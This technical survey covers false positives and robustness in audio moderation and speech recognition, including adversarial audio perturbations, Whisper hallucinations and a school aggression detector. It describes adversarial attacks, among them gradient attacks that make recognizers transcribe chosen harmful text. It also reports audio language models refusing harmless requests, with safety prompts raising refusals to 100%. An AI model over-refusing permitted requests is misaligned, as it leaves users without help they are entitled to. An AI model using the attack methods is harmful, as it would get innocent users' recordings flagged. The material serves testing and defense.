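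In one study, researchers attacked a model that recognizes short commands such as "yes" and "stop". For each command, they created a universal perturbation, a single added sound that makes the model misclassify many different recordings of that command. The standard measurement of the added sound's relative loudness is its peak level minus the recording's peak level, both in decibels. Earlier papers had accepted results of −32 decibels or lower. About 90% or more of the recordings of each command met that limit.

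At −32 decibels, the added sound peaks at about one fortieth of the speech's peak, but it can still be stronger than the background in the pauses. If the speech peaks at 1 and the background between words is at 0.01, an added sound at 0.025 is two and a half times as strong as the background. When Vadillo and Santana measured average levels outside the spoken word, most recordings exceeded the −32 decibel limit, about half of them by more than 12 decibels.

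In a listening test, 18 people misidentified the command in only 13 of 216 clips, and 9 of those 13 were unaltered. In another test, they heard the original and the altered clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. They were right in 97.2% of trials with quiet recordings, 91.7% with medium ones and 55.6% with loud ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack was hidden only in the loud recordings.

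People still heard the right word, so the attacks kept the label, but most were audible. This does not show that every audio attack is audible. Vadillo and Santana chose universal perturbations because they had already concluded that people could not hear the quieter ones they had made for single recordings. A later version of the study, by Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), used 36 listeners and again found that the standard measurements do not reliably predict what people notice.

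Even attacks designed around human hearing can be noticeable. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes attacks that hide the added sound beneath louder parts of the recording. In versions also made to withstand distortions such as room echo, 83% of listeners heard noise, compared with 6% for the original recordings and 100% for robust attacks without the hiding step.

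The listening test in *SirenAttack* (2019) also found clear words and audible noise. Participants recognized 93.5% of the original commands and 92.0% of the attacked ones, and nobody heard the command that the attacker wanted the model to output. About half described the attacked clips as noisy or a little noisy.

That test took place online, where researchers can't control participants' hearing or headphones. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that a claim of inaudibility needs a soundproof room and controlled headphones. Its own online test therefore checked only whether the altered clips sounded plausible. Poor headphones can hide a faint hiss, so an online panel is more likely to miss an audible change than to report hearing an inaudible one.

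*Dompteur* (2021) describes a defense for speech recognizers that aims to make attacks audible instead of preventing them. Attacks on the protected recognizer still succeeded, but only by adding sound that people could hear in a listening test.

An audible change can still keep the label. Hu and colleagues point out that a change to an image has to keep the label if people can't see it, but that each visible change needs its own argument. For speech commands, the listening tests provide that argument. For moderation, testers would have to ask listeners whether the remark still seemed harmless.

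### When the label changes and the answer does not

A small change can also alter the correct label without altering the model's answer. An equality test then passes, although the model is wrong about the changed input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an input an invariance adversarial example. In their notation, O(x) is the label people would give x, and the changed input x\* satisfies three conditions:

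f(x\*) = f(x), O(x\*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here the model's answer stays the same while people's label changes, which is the reverse of an ordinary small-norm attack, where people's label is supposed to stay the same.

Tramèr and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that people would see a different digit, while limiting how much each pixel could change. A program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original toward it within that limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%.

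They then tested a model proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep the original label even when that label was no longer right.

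An ordinary model made fewer of these errors than five models designed to resist attacks. On the program's images that people relabeled at the 0.4 budget, the ordinary model agreed with people 51% of the time, while the other five agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

A norm does not measure whether a change alters the label a person would give. Suppose that a change of size 0.35 turns a particular 3 into a 5, while a smudge of size 0.4 leaves it looking like a 3. No single budget guarantees the right label for both changed images, because a model made to ignore all changes up to 0.3 may still misclassify the smudged 3, and one made to ignore all changes up to 0.4 must classify the 5 as a 3.

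A distance measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest labeled neighbor.

The experiments used only digits, because no one had yet trained strongly robust models for harder images, but the same mismatch exists in photographs. The researchers made two altered copies of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one, they replaced the bird with a pineapple. In the other, they added random noise that was the same size as that change in the norm they used, but that people could not see.

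Speech has the same problem, because one short word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Adding "not" to "I'm going to hurt you" turns a threat into a reassurance. The word might last 0.2 seconds, which is 3,200 of the 240,000 samples in a fifteen-second clip, or about 1.3%. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of 784 pixels, or 2.6%. A filter trained to ignore any change to so few samples would keep flagging the reassurance. An equality test would pass this false positive, but a test that requires the label to change would catch it.

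### Words, emotion and speaker

Whether a change keeps the label depends on what the label describes, as Cho and colleagues found with synonyms. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about a building doesn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may make the review more positive.

The label on a speech recording might describe the words, the speaker's emotion or the speaker's identity. Raising the pitch by four semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.26, so a voice at 120 hertz moves to about 151. The words stay the same, even in a language such as Mandarin, where the rise and fall of pitch distinguishes words, because every pitch rises by the same ratio. But people often speak at a higher pitch when they are angry or frightened, so the same change can make a calm voice sound agitated.

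Roughness can have a similar effect. Screams and harsh shouting contain rapid fluctuations in loudness, dozens of times a second, which listeners tend to hear as alarming. A tester can imitate this by multiplying each sample x(t) by a factor that rises and falls:

x′(t) = x(t) · [1 + 0.5 · sin(2π · 70t)]

This varies the strength of the sound between half and one and a half times its original value, 70 times a second. Listeners would probably still understand every word, but a firm "get over here" might sound like a threat.

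The table gives the likely effect of several changes at moderate settings. These entries are judgments that a tester would need to confirm with listeners.

| Change | Same words? | Same emotion? | Same speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the volume down slightly | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Raise the pitch by four semitones | Yes | May sound agitated | May sound like someone else |
| Add roughness | Usually | May sound angry or alarmed | Usually |
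| Add faint background hiss | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Have another person repeat the remark calmly | Yes | Only if the original was calm | No |
| Replace one word, in the same voice and tone | No | Usually | Yes |

A moderation label usually depends on both words and tone, so neither column is enough alone. An audio aggression detector, such as those some schools use, depends mainly on the emotion column. Expecting the same label after raising the pitch may be a bad relation for such a detector, even though it works well for a speech recognizer.

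A metamorphic relation that wrongly assumes the label stays the same can also favor the filter that gives the wrong answer. Suppose added roughness makes a benign remark sound threatening. A cascade that receives the same transcript as before will still label the remark benign and pass the test, while a filter that uses tone may correctly flag it and fail. Listeners' ratings of Wang and colleagues' altered clips could not settle such cases, because the listeners heard only harmful sentences.

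### Screening relations before use

Automatic screening can remove some bad tests with little effort. Huang and colleagues built a program that scores how close a changed sentence is in meaning to the original and how natural it sounds. It gives extra weight to the words around each edit, because a single replaced word barely affects the average over a long sentence. Keeping only tests with high scores reduced the share of spurious failures from 44% to 26.2%.

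Automatic checks of images are also imperfect. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that check whether an image resembles a classifier's training data, but not whether its label has stayed the same. The programs' results matched people's judgments 78% of the time. They rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people could read 61% of them. They accepted every image that Sinvad made from a pizza, but people recognized a real object in only 60% of those images.

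For audio, there is not even a basic measure of what people hear. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country that a mathematical one is very difficult to devise, and that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

Another approach is to screen the relation before making any tests. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for testing neural networks that imitate physics simulations. A relation must have a basis in physics or in how the software works. The input must meet the relation's preconditions, and the outputs must still be comparable after the change. The difference that counts as a failure must also be larger than the measurement error.

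Under these rules, a tester can keep a relation, use it only as a stress test, reject it, or defer the decision until there is more evidence. In a simulation of flow around a cylinder, Li and colleagues kept the relation that renumbering the points should change nothing. They used mirror symmetry only as a stress test, because its preconditions held only approximately. For air flowing around a wing, they rejected a relation that assumes air cannot be compressed.

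A tester could adapt the rules to a moderation filter, although they were not written for classifiers. For example, raising the volume by 6 decibels should leave the label the same because the words and the speaker don't change. The increase roughly doubles every sample, so if the file stores values between −1 and 1, any clip that peaks above 0.5 will distort, and the tester should exclude it. The label must also mean the same thing before and after, which is doubtful if the policy treats loud remarks differently. If listeners disagree about 5% of the original clips, a rise of one percentage point in the failure rate is weak evidence against the filter. Raising the pitch might qualify only as a stress test, because a new label would show that the filter is sensitive to pitch but not that it had made an error.

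Applying such rules takes expert time, since someone has to record the basis, preconditions, tolerance and exclusions for every relation. Listening tests also cost money, but not necessarily much. Huang and colleagues paid £300 for judgments on 500 tests, or 60 pence per test for three people's opinions, at about £5 an hour. At that rate, having people judge 300 altered harmless clips for each of 14 relations, or 4,200 clips in total, would cost £2,520. If none of the 300 clips for a relation sounded harmful, the tester could be 95% confident that the change makes fewer than 1% of such clips harmful.

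It would be much cheaper to run the filter first and play people only the clips whose labels changed. If 2% of the 4,200 clips changed label, the listening test would cost about £50. This would identify the spurious failures but miss every clip that had become harmful while the filter still labeled it benign.

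## Experiments in which harmless sound is classified as harmful

Once a tester knows that a change leaves harmless remarks harmless, they can count how often a filter flags the changed versions. Researchers have seldom published that count for audio, but it can be calculated from one small table by Wang and colleagues. Experiments on speech recognizers and audio language models help explain what causes these errors.

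### A filter retrained on altered clips

The main product tests by Wang and colleagues started from harmful clips, so they could find only false negatives. A smaller experiment in the same paper applied 12 relations to 100 insulting, 100 pornographic and 100 benign clips. Ten relations produced one version of each clip, the pitch relation produced two (higher and lower), and the relation that changes the speech itself produced three (similar-sounding words, an Indian accent and a Singaporean accent), for a total of 4,500 altered clips. The researchers kept a fifth of these for testing and used another fifth, about 900 clips, to retrain the Roblox voice safety classifier.

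The paper reports the results only as percentages, which can be converted into counts using the size of the test set. Most relations have 20 benign test clips, so a 5% error rate is one clip. Pitch has 40, so 7.5% is three clips, and the speech changes have 60, so 6.7% is four.

| Change | Benign clips tested | Flagged before retraining | Flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-sounding words and accents | 60 | 1 | 4 |
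| Pitch | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| Ring modulation (a metallic effect) | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Tremolo | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Distortion | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Echo | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverb | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed, stereo position, noise, compression and bass boost | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **300** | **4 (1.3%)** | **12 (4.0%)** |

The same conversion for harmful clips gives 354 misses out of 600 before retraining (59%) and 40 after (6.7%). Retraining fixed most false negatives, but false positives tripled. Wang and colleagues mention a "slight decrease" in accuracy on benign clips and consider it acceptable given the gain on harmful ones.

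With so few errors, the true rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.4% before retraining and from 2.1% to 6.9% after it. Both versions of the filter were tested on the same clips, so whether chance could explain the rise depends on which clips each version got wrong. If the 4 original errors are among the 12 later ones, retraining added eight errors and removed none, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two sets don't overlap, the probability is about 8%. These figures assume that the clips are independent, and they may not be. If the researchers applied every alteration to the same 100 benign recordings, one recording could account for several errors.

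The paper gives no false positive rate for unaltered benign clips, so it is also unclear how many of the errors come from the changes. If Wang and colleagues used a threshold like the one behind Roblox's published figures, which flags 1% of benign speech, 4 errors in 300 is about what the filter would produce on unaltered clips. The closest thing to a baseline in their data is the change in stereo position, which never altered the academic model's label in the main experiment. The retrained filter flagged none of the 20 benign clips with that change, but with so few clips the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

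The choice of training clips may explain part of the rise. Two-thirds of the clips were harmful, whereas on most platforms only a few percent of speech is. A classifier trained on such a mixture tends to give higher harmful scores to all clips, because "harmful" was usually the right answer in training. If that happened here, a higher threshold would undo some of the rise. The paper gives only labels at one threshold, not scores, so readers can't tell how many more harmful clips the classifier would then miss.

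Before retraining, the changes mostly made this filter less likely to flag anything. With the bass boosted, it missed all 40 harmful clips and flagged none of the 20 benign ones. The invented filter in the earlier worked example instead flagged benign clips when the bass went up. Whether a change makes a filter flag more or fewer clips depends on the model, so a tester has to measure the effect for each filter, and again after retraining.

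The four errors on changed words and accents matter most for ordinary users, since people can't switch off an accent. However, the paper combines the two accents with the word changes, so all four errors might come from the word changes. The classifier in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, which detects spoken attempts to manipulate voice assistants, flagged 1 of 647 safe test clips. That clip had a non-native accent and two people talking over each other.

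### Text that nobody spoke

In a cascade, a harmless sound can also cause a false positive if the speech recognizer turns it into harmful text. The best-studied case is Whisper, an open speech recognizer from OpenAI that some moderation filters use. *AudioGuard*, for example, produces its transcripts with the large-v3 version.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files that contained no speech. Most came from public collections of everyday sounds, and the researchers removed anything tagged as a voice or music. They also included artificial noise and silence. The correct transcript for each file is empty, so any words are an error. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of the files.

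Most of the text Whisper invented was harmless. "Thank you" made up a quarter of it and "thanks for watching" another tenth, probably because Whisper learned from video subtitles. But the output also included an obscene threat of violence. A text classifier given this transcript would be right to flag it, and the warning would go to someone who had uploaded a recording of, for example, a fan or a barking dog.

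Barański and colleagues don't report how much of the invented text was offensive, so their 40.3% is not a false positive rate. They published the full list of outputs, about 41,000 different texts. An operator could run its own text classifier over that list to see how many it flags. Because common phrases such as "thank you" dominate, the operator should weight each text by how often it occurred.

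Suppose that a tenth of the clips on a platform contain no speech, that the recognizer invents text for 40% of those, and that 1 in 200 of the invented texts reads as abusive. Only the 40% comes from an experiment. Out of 100,000 clips, 10,000 would have no speech, 4,000 of those would get invented text, and 20 would be flagged. That is a low rate, but 20 false positives would be noticeable if only 100 of the clips were really harmful.

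The length of a recording had a large effect on how often Whisper invented text. When the researchers cut or repeated 200 sound files to fixed lengths, this happened for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths, so one test can't show that a sound is safe.

### Adding sound around speech

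Another experiment by Barański and colleagues is in effect a metamorphic test, although they don't call it one. The seed inputs were 80 speech recordings, about ten seconds long on average, that Whisper transcribed correctly. The researchers added a non-speech sound before the speech, after it, or both. This adds no words, so the metamorphic relation requires the transcript to stay the same. Any extra text is therefore an error, and they could detect it without listening to any of the 416,000 follow-up files.

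This relation has two advantages over most relations for moderation labels. Whether somebody said a word is a much clearer question than whether a remark is a threat. The seed transcripts were also known to be correct, so a violation can't be caused by an incorrect seed transcript.

The table shows the share of files in which the researchers detected invented text when the added sound did not overlap the speech.

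| Length of each added sound | Files with detected invented text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

Running the noise under the speech as well made little difference, and the rate at 30 seconds was 46.1%. The rate rises sharply once a file is longer than 30 seconds, the amount of audio Whisper processes at a time. Whisper uses extra rules to join the pieces of longer files, and Barański and colleagues suspect that these rules contribute to the problem. When they replaced the added sounds with silence, they still detected invented text in 17.1% of files, compared with 21.1% for sounds of the same range of lengths.

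They counted a file if its transcript contained a phrase from a list of common inventions or if Whisper got stuck repeating something, so the count would miss rarer inventions. However, more than three-quarters of the detected cases at thirty seconds involved repetition. A harmless sentence repeated ten times usually remains harmless, so many of these errors would leave a moderation label unchanged. The transcript relation is stricter than the label relation, and a tester measuring false positives would need to run the transcripts through the text classifier and count how many labels change.

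The results also suggest an easy test for any cascade. A tester can attach half a minute of traffic noise to benign clips that the filter handles correctly, then check both the transcript and the label. Barański and colleagues call the adversarial examples they study "accidental" because nobody makes such recordings to fool a recognizer.

### Measurements and fixes from 2026

Later measurements of the same model vary widely. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop also counts as output, all three figures are 100%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports rates of 21.35%, 44.25% and 76.08% on three collections of sounds.

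The 21.35% and the 89.9% come from the same model and the same sound collection, though from different selections of clips. One likely reason for the gap is a setting. Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and its standard software discards the transcript if that estimate is above 0.6. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used this rule. Zolkepli tested the model without Whisper's usual safeguards and points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models, doesn't offer this one. Two companies could therefore run the same recognizer and get very different numbers of invented transcripts. (The 21.35% also needs some caution, because the paper gives exactly the same figure for a much smaller Whisper model.)

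The error rate also depends on the choice of recordings. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips in which large-v3 produced words without speech or got stuck repeating itself. He found these errors in 54.70% of clips from a collection of unedited YouTube audio, 0.41% from a collection of podcasts and videos cut to the spoken parts, and 0.01% from carefully read speech. A vendor that tests a filter on clean, trimmed speech would rarely see these errors.

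The simplest fix is to remove the parts of a recording that contain no speech before transcribing it. In the experiments by Barański and colleagues, the speech detector SileroVAD cut the share of files with detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. (The rate can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error.) Deleting repetitions and listed phrases from the transcript afterwards necessarily reduced detected inventions to zero, because the researchers used the same list to detect them. A list of common phrases may also miss a rare obscene threat.

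Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead change the model's calculations while it runs. They compared sounds for which Whisper invented text with sounds for which it correctly produced nothing, and looked at the long list of numbers, h, that the model computes at one of its later stages. They found a few directions in which the two groups differ most, and subtract the part of h that lies along them:

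h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here B holds the directions, four of them for large-v3, and α sets how much to remove. Removing them makes Whisper assign a higher probability to "no speech", so its standard rule discards more transcripts. Applying the change to every clip reduced the share of sounds with invented text to between 0.18% and 1.50% on the three collections, but the model also discarded over 10% of real speech. The researchers therefore prefer to apply it only when Whisper gives "no speech" a probability of at least 5% before the change. That version left 1.15% to 8.38% of sounds with invented text and discarded 1.40% to 2.86% of real speech.

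In moderation, any discarded sentence could be a missed threat. A separate speech detector discarded no real speech in the same comparison, but it left more inventions, averaging 5.24% against 4.09% for the selective version of the new method. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest sending uncertain clips to a person or a second recognizer instead of dropping them.

Retraining Whisper has the same tradeoff. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of the model whose training included sounds with an empty transcript as the correct answer. It produced words for 9.3% of the non-speech clips, but recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original. It had become less likely to output any text, but a test using only non-speech clips would still rank it first.

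Zolkepli trains on both recordings without speech and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. He used software to speak these phrases aloud and paired the recordings with their correct transcripts. This trains the model to output "thanks for watching" when someone says it, but not when a fridge hums. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the spoken phrases. The model trained with them invented less text on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs, and recovered more spoken phrases in 32.

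Zolkepli's best model produced words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, it still produced words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%. Zolkepli included many of those recordings because the original model had failed on them, which inflates the 99.9% figure. Accuracy in other languages got worse, and he didn't test phone-quality audio.

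### When the background changes the meaning

A system may misjudge a clip even when its speech recognizer gets every word right, because background sound can change what the words mean. "How do I break this window?" might suggest a burglary in a quiet room, but a rescue if sirens and a fire crew can be heard in the background.

Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested 12 audio language models on requests of this type in *AOR-Bench*. These models take in sound and answer in words, so the researchers measured refusals instead of labels. Refusing a harmless request is similar to a false positive, but the two rates are not interchangeable because a model may refuse for reasons other than judging the request harmful.

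One experiment used background sound made for 50 scenes, including kitchens, farms, sports and emergencies, and combined each scene with 10 synthetic spoken requests. Each request sounds harmful alone but harmless in its scene. Annotators checked 50 of the 500 combinations and judged 92.0% of the requests harmful from the speech alone and 95.3% of the full clips harmless. The 12 models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the full clips.

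In metamorphic terms, adding the background is a must-change edit. A model should refuse the speech alone and answer once it hears the scene. Yang and colleagues publish the refusal rate for the full clips, O, and a score M that combines it with T, the refusal rate for the speech alone:

M = 2T(1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

Solving for T makes it possible to compare the two rates directly.

| Model | Refused with speech alone (correct) | Refused with the harmless background (wrong) |
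|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |

The background barely changed GPT-Audio's overall refusal rate, but Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio refused far less often when it was present. These two models may have recognized the scene, or the background may have made the harmful-sounding words harder to detect. An experiment with an unrelated background, such as restaurant noise behind a request about a burglary, would help separate these explanations.

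Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate for every model. The models could therefore use this information when they got it as text, which supports the idea that many of them fail to use it when it is in the audio. Asking GPT-Audio to reason about the background and the request together before answering reduced its refusals from 43% to 18%. A system prompt that emphasized safety raised refusals to as high as 100%.

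### Same words, different voice

Yang and colleagues also varied the speaker's sex, emotion and speed while keeping the words and the background the same. Their 3,000 clips appear to be six versions of each of the 500 combinations. This is close to an equality test, since a harmless request should stay harmless whether a man or a woman makes it.

The speaker's voice did affect how often some models refused requests. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% and 41.7%. Emotion had smaller effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 65.8% of neutral requests, 67.3% of fearful ones and 68.5% of happy ones, while Qwen3-Omni refused fewer happy or fearful requests than neutral ones. Faster speech led to more refusals from the Gemini model and fewer from MiMo-V2-Omni. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern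 across models, and suggest that current models may not pick up these vocal features well.

Differences between averages probably understate how many decisions changed. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap of eight points means at least 40 of 500 requests got a different decision in the female voice. If the model also newly refused some requests in that voice, more decisions changed, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A metamorphic tester would compare the two decisions for each request, over several runs.

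These experiments provide little evidence about anger, the emotion most likely to matter to a moderation filter. Yang and colleagues list angry speech among their variations, but the figures they discuss are for happy, neutral and fearful voices. The results also do not show how often a harmless remark that sounds harmless would become a false positive, because every request in the benchmark sounds harmful on its own.

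### Does hearing the speech reduce false positives?

A classifier with access to the audio might recognize when a harsh-looking sentence was friendly. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* tested this idea on 1,954 short clips in English and Spanish. The researchers ran a toxicity detector called MuTox on each clip twice, once with the sound and the transcript and once with the transcript alone, so differences between the two runs come from access to the sound.

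When clips mentioned a group of people, such as women or Muslims, the false positive rate rose for the transcript-only version and fell for the version with sound. The version with sound produced no false positives for clips mentioning Muslims. The researchers suggest that the detector, having learned from both speech and text, relies on mentions of groups as a clue when it doesn't have the sound.

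This is some evidence that listening to the speech helps, but other results in the paper weaken it. Detoxify, a text-only detector, also had a low false positive rate that fell when clips mentioned a group. MuTox with sound had the lowest overall score of the four detectors. It was more often right than its transcript-only version when it flagged a clip, but it missed more toxic clips, so part of its advantage may come from flagging fewer clips. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and did not run significance tests.

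Some of the false positives are also debatable. For 48 clips, the annotators either agreed that they couldn't tell whether the speech was toxic or failed to reach a consensus. In one, they couldn't tell whether the speaker was swearing at people in jest. The paper counts a flag on any of these clips as a false positive. MuTox with sound and Detoxify flagged none of them, but since nobody knew the correct labels, this is better evidence that they avoid flagging unclear speech than that they are accurate.

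### Noise and the newest safety classifiers

Recent audio safety classifiers have high reported accuracy, but it is hard to infer their false positive rates under noise from those figures. The test clips for *AudioGuard* include harmless ones that its developers chose to be confusing, such as a siren in a film or a lesson that uses sensitive words. On non-speech sound, the system had an accuracy of 87.6%, higher than the general audio models in the comparison. That figure combines safe and unsafe clips, so the errors could be missed gunshots, harmless sirens classified as harmful, or harmful sounds assigned to the wrong category.

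AudioGuard's design suggests that false positives are more likely from rules with only one condition. The operator writes rules that can combine scores for sounds, such as a child's voice or gunfire, with scores for the transcript. A rule applies only if every score in it passes its threshold. For example, if a rule requires both a child's voice and sexual content, it won't flag a conversation about homework, even if a change in pitch makes an adult sound like a child. But a car backfiring could trigger a rule that requires only gunfire.

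The developers also trained the text part on sentences that they had converted to speech and back into text, so that it would tolerate recognition errors. This should help with misheard words but probably helps less with invented text, because clean synthetic speech has few of the long stretches of noise that cause it.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* reports a false positive rate of 0.15%, or 1 of 647 safe clips. Voice actors recorded those clips in a studio. Because there were so few clips, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9% even for studio recordings. The company that made the classifier warns that it has not measured the classifier's performance with background noise, phone compression, echo or cheap microphones. Noise also played a role in missed detections, since four of the seven harmful clips that the classifier missed had loud backgrounds.

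### Deliberate attacks

Someone might want another person's harmless recording to be flagged, for instance to have it taken down. This possibility dates back at least to 2018, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published *Audio Adversarial Examples*. With full access to an open speech recognizer, they used gradients to slightly alter recordings so that the recognizer would output a sentence of their choice. In principle, that sentence could be a threat, which the text classifier in a cascade would then flag.

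Gradient attacks can make speech recognizers transcribe harmless speech as harmful text. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* also cites studies in which added noise made recognizers transcribe harmful content that nobody had spoken. These results don't establish how often such an attack would work against a complete moderation filter. Wang and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD against open moderation models, but don't report how often those attacks caused a benign clip to be flagged. Success rates may differ greatly between attacks that make harmful clips pass as benign and attacks that get benign clips flagged. In the retraining experiment, bass boost made the Roblox classifier misclassify every harmful clip but no benign ones.

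An outsider would also lack access to a commercial product's gradients. An accidental false positive requires only a recording that happens to contain a harmless sound the classifier mistakes for a harmful one.

### How many flags would be correct

What these error rates mean for users depends on how rare harmful clips are. If p is the share of clips that are harmful, r is the share of harmful clips that the filter catches and q is its false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

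pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

Suppose 1 clip in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of harmful clips. Out of 100,000 clips, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The table shows the results at three false positive rates from the experiments above.

| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Benign clips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | VoiceSHIELD-Small, studio recordings | 150 | 37.5% |
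| 1.3% | Roblox classifier on altered clips, before retraining | 1,299 | 6.5% |
| 4.0% | Roblox classifier on altered clips, after retraining | 3,996 | 2.2% |

At a false positive rate of 4%, the filter wrongly flags about 44 people's clips for every harmful clip it catches. If a human reviewer checks every flag, they have to listen to about 45 clips to find one that breaks the rules.

The table holds detection at 90% to isolate the effect of false positives, but retraining also raised detection of altered harmful clips from 41% to 93%. With these figures, the retrained filter catches about 52 more harmful clips per 100,000 clips and wrongly flags about 2,660 more benign ones, or roughly 51 extra false positives for each additional harmful clip caught. An operator that is looking for threats to children and reviews every flag might accept that ratio, but one that automatically mutes people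 probably should not.

These totals also assume that every clip has been altered. If only one clip in five is altered and the filter flags 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate at the higher figure is 1.6%, and 5.3% of flags are correct. The actual share of altered clips depends on the platform and its users' microphones and connections.

For half of all flags to be correct under the same assumptions, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. A test with 300 benign clips can't show that a filter's rate is that low, even if the filter flags none of them. To be 95% confident, a tester would need about 3,300 benign clips with no false positives, and that many again for each distortion whose rate is reported separately.

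## False alarms observed in products in use

Observing a product in use can show that it makes errors and which speakers they affect. It seldom shows which feature of the sound caused an error, because real recordings differ in many ways at once. It also seldom gives an overall error rate, because people notice when a product wrongly flags them, but nobody counts the harmless clips it lets through. The best-documented cases date from 2019 to 2023. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mainly companies' own figures and users' complaints.

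### A school aggression detector in 2019

*Methodology* describes a test that Kao and Gillum ran for the news organization ProPublica. They bought a microphone that Louroe sold for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, and licensed its aggression detection software, made by Sound Intelligence. The software does not use the meaning of words. It converts features of the sound into a score from 0 to 1 dozens of times a second, and raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for long enough.

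The testers recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two high schools, one in Queens, New York, and one in Westport, Connecticut. During about two hours of group games such as Pictionary, they saw no aggression, real or acted. The detector triggered 565 times, or about once every 13 seconds. Screams and shouts, including students calling out answers, caused 402 of these false positives. Loud discussion caused 75, laughter 43, cheering 42, and applause or singing the other 3.

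A school would have received fewer alerts than that, because the device sends one notification for several alarms close together. Kao and Gillum give the settings in *Reverse-Engineering an Audio Aggression Detection Algorithm*, a conference paper on the same test. On Sound Intelligence's advice, they used medium sensitivity and required a sound to be 10 decibels above the background for half a second. A school that followed the original recommendation of 5 decibels might have had more false positives, because quieter sounds would also have met the threshold.

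The students also worked in pairs. They acted out scenes of fear, frustration and anger. They also sang and tried to scream aggressively. The laughs and coughs were spontaneous. Two annotators called a scream aggressive if they agreed that a reasonable school administrator would be concerned and investigate, and a third annotator settled disagreements.

| Sound | Triggered the detector | Total | Share |
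|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 30 | 65 | 46% |
| Non-aggressive scream or shout | 17 | 50 | 34% |
| Cough | 4 | 11 | 36% |
| Laugh | 16 | 54 | 30% |
| Singing | 3 | 16 | 19% |

The detector missed more than half of the aggressive screams. It responded to them 12 percentage points more often than to the non-aggressive ones, but with so few clips the difference could be chance (95% confidence interval about −6 to +30). It also triggered 27 times on normal speech. In the paired sessions, where students screamed on request, 30 of its 97 triggers were for aggressive sounds. Aggression is much rarer in an ordinary school day, so an even smaller share of alarms would probably be correct.

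### Pitch and vocal strain

Kao and Gillum compared sounds that triggered the detector with sounds that did not. The sounds that triggered it stood out for their high pitch, flatter spectral tilt and spectral whitening. A flatter spectral tilt means that the high frequencies are nearly as strong as the low ones, as they often are in a stressed voice. Spectral whitening means that a voice loses its clear tone and becomes more like noise.

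One common measure of whitening is spectral flatness. It divides the geometric mean of the power at each frequency, P₁ to Pₙ, by the ordinary mean:

flatness = (P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ)^(1/n) / [(P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n]

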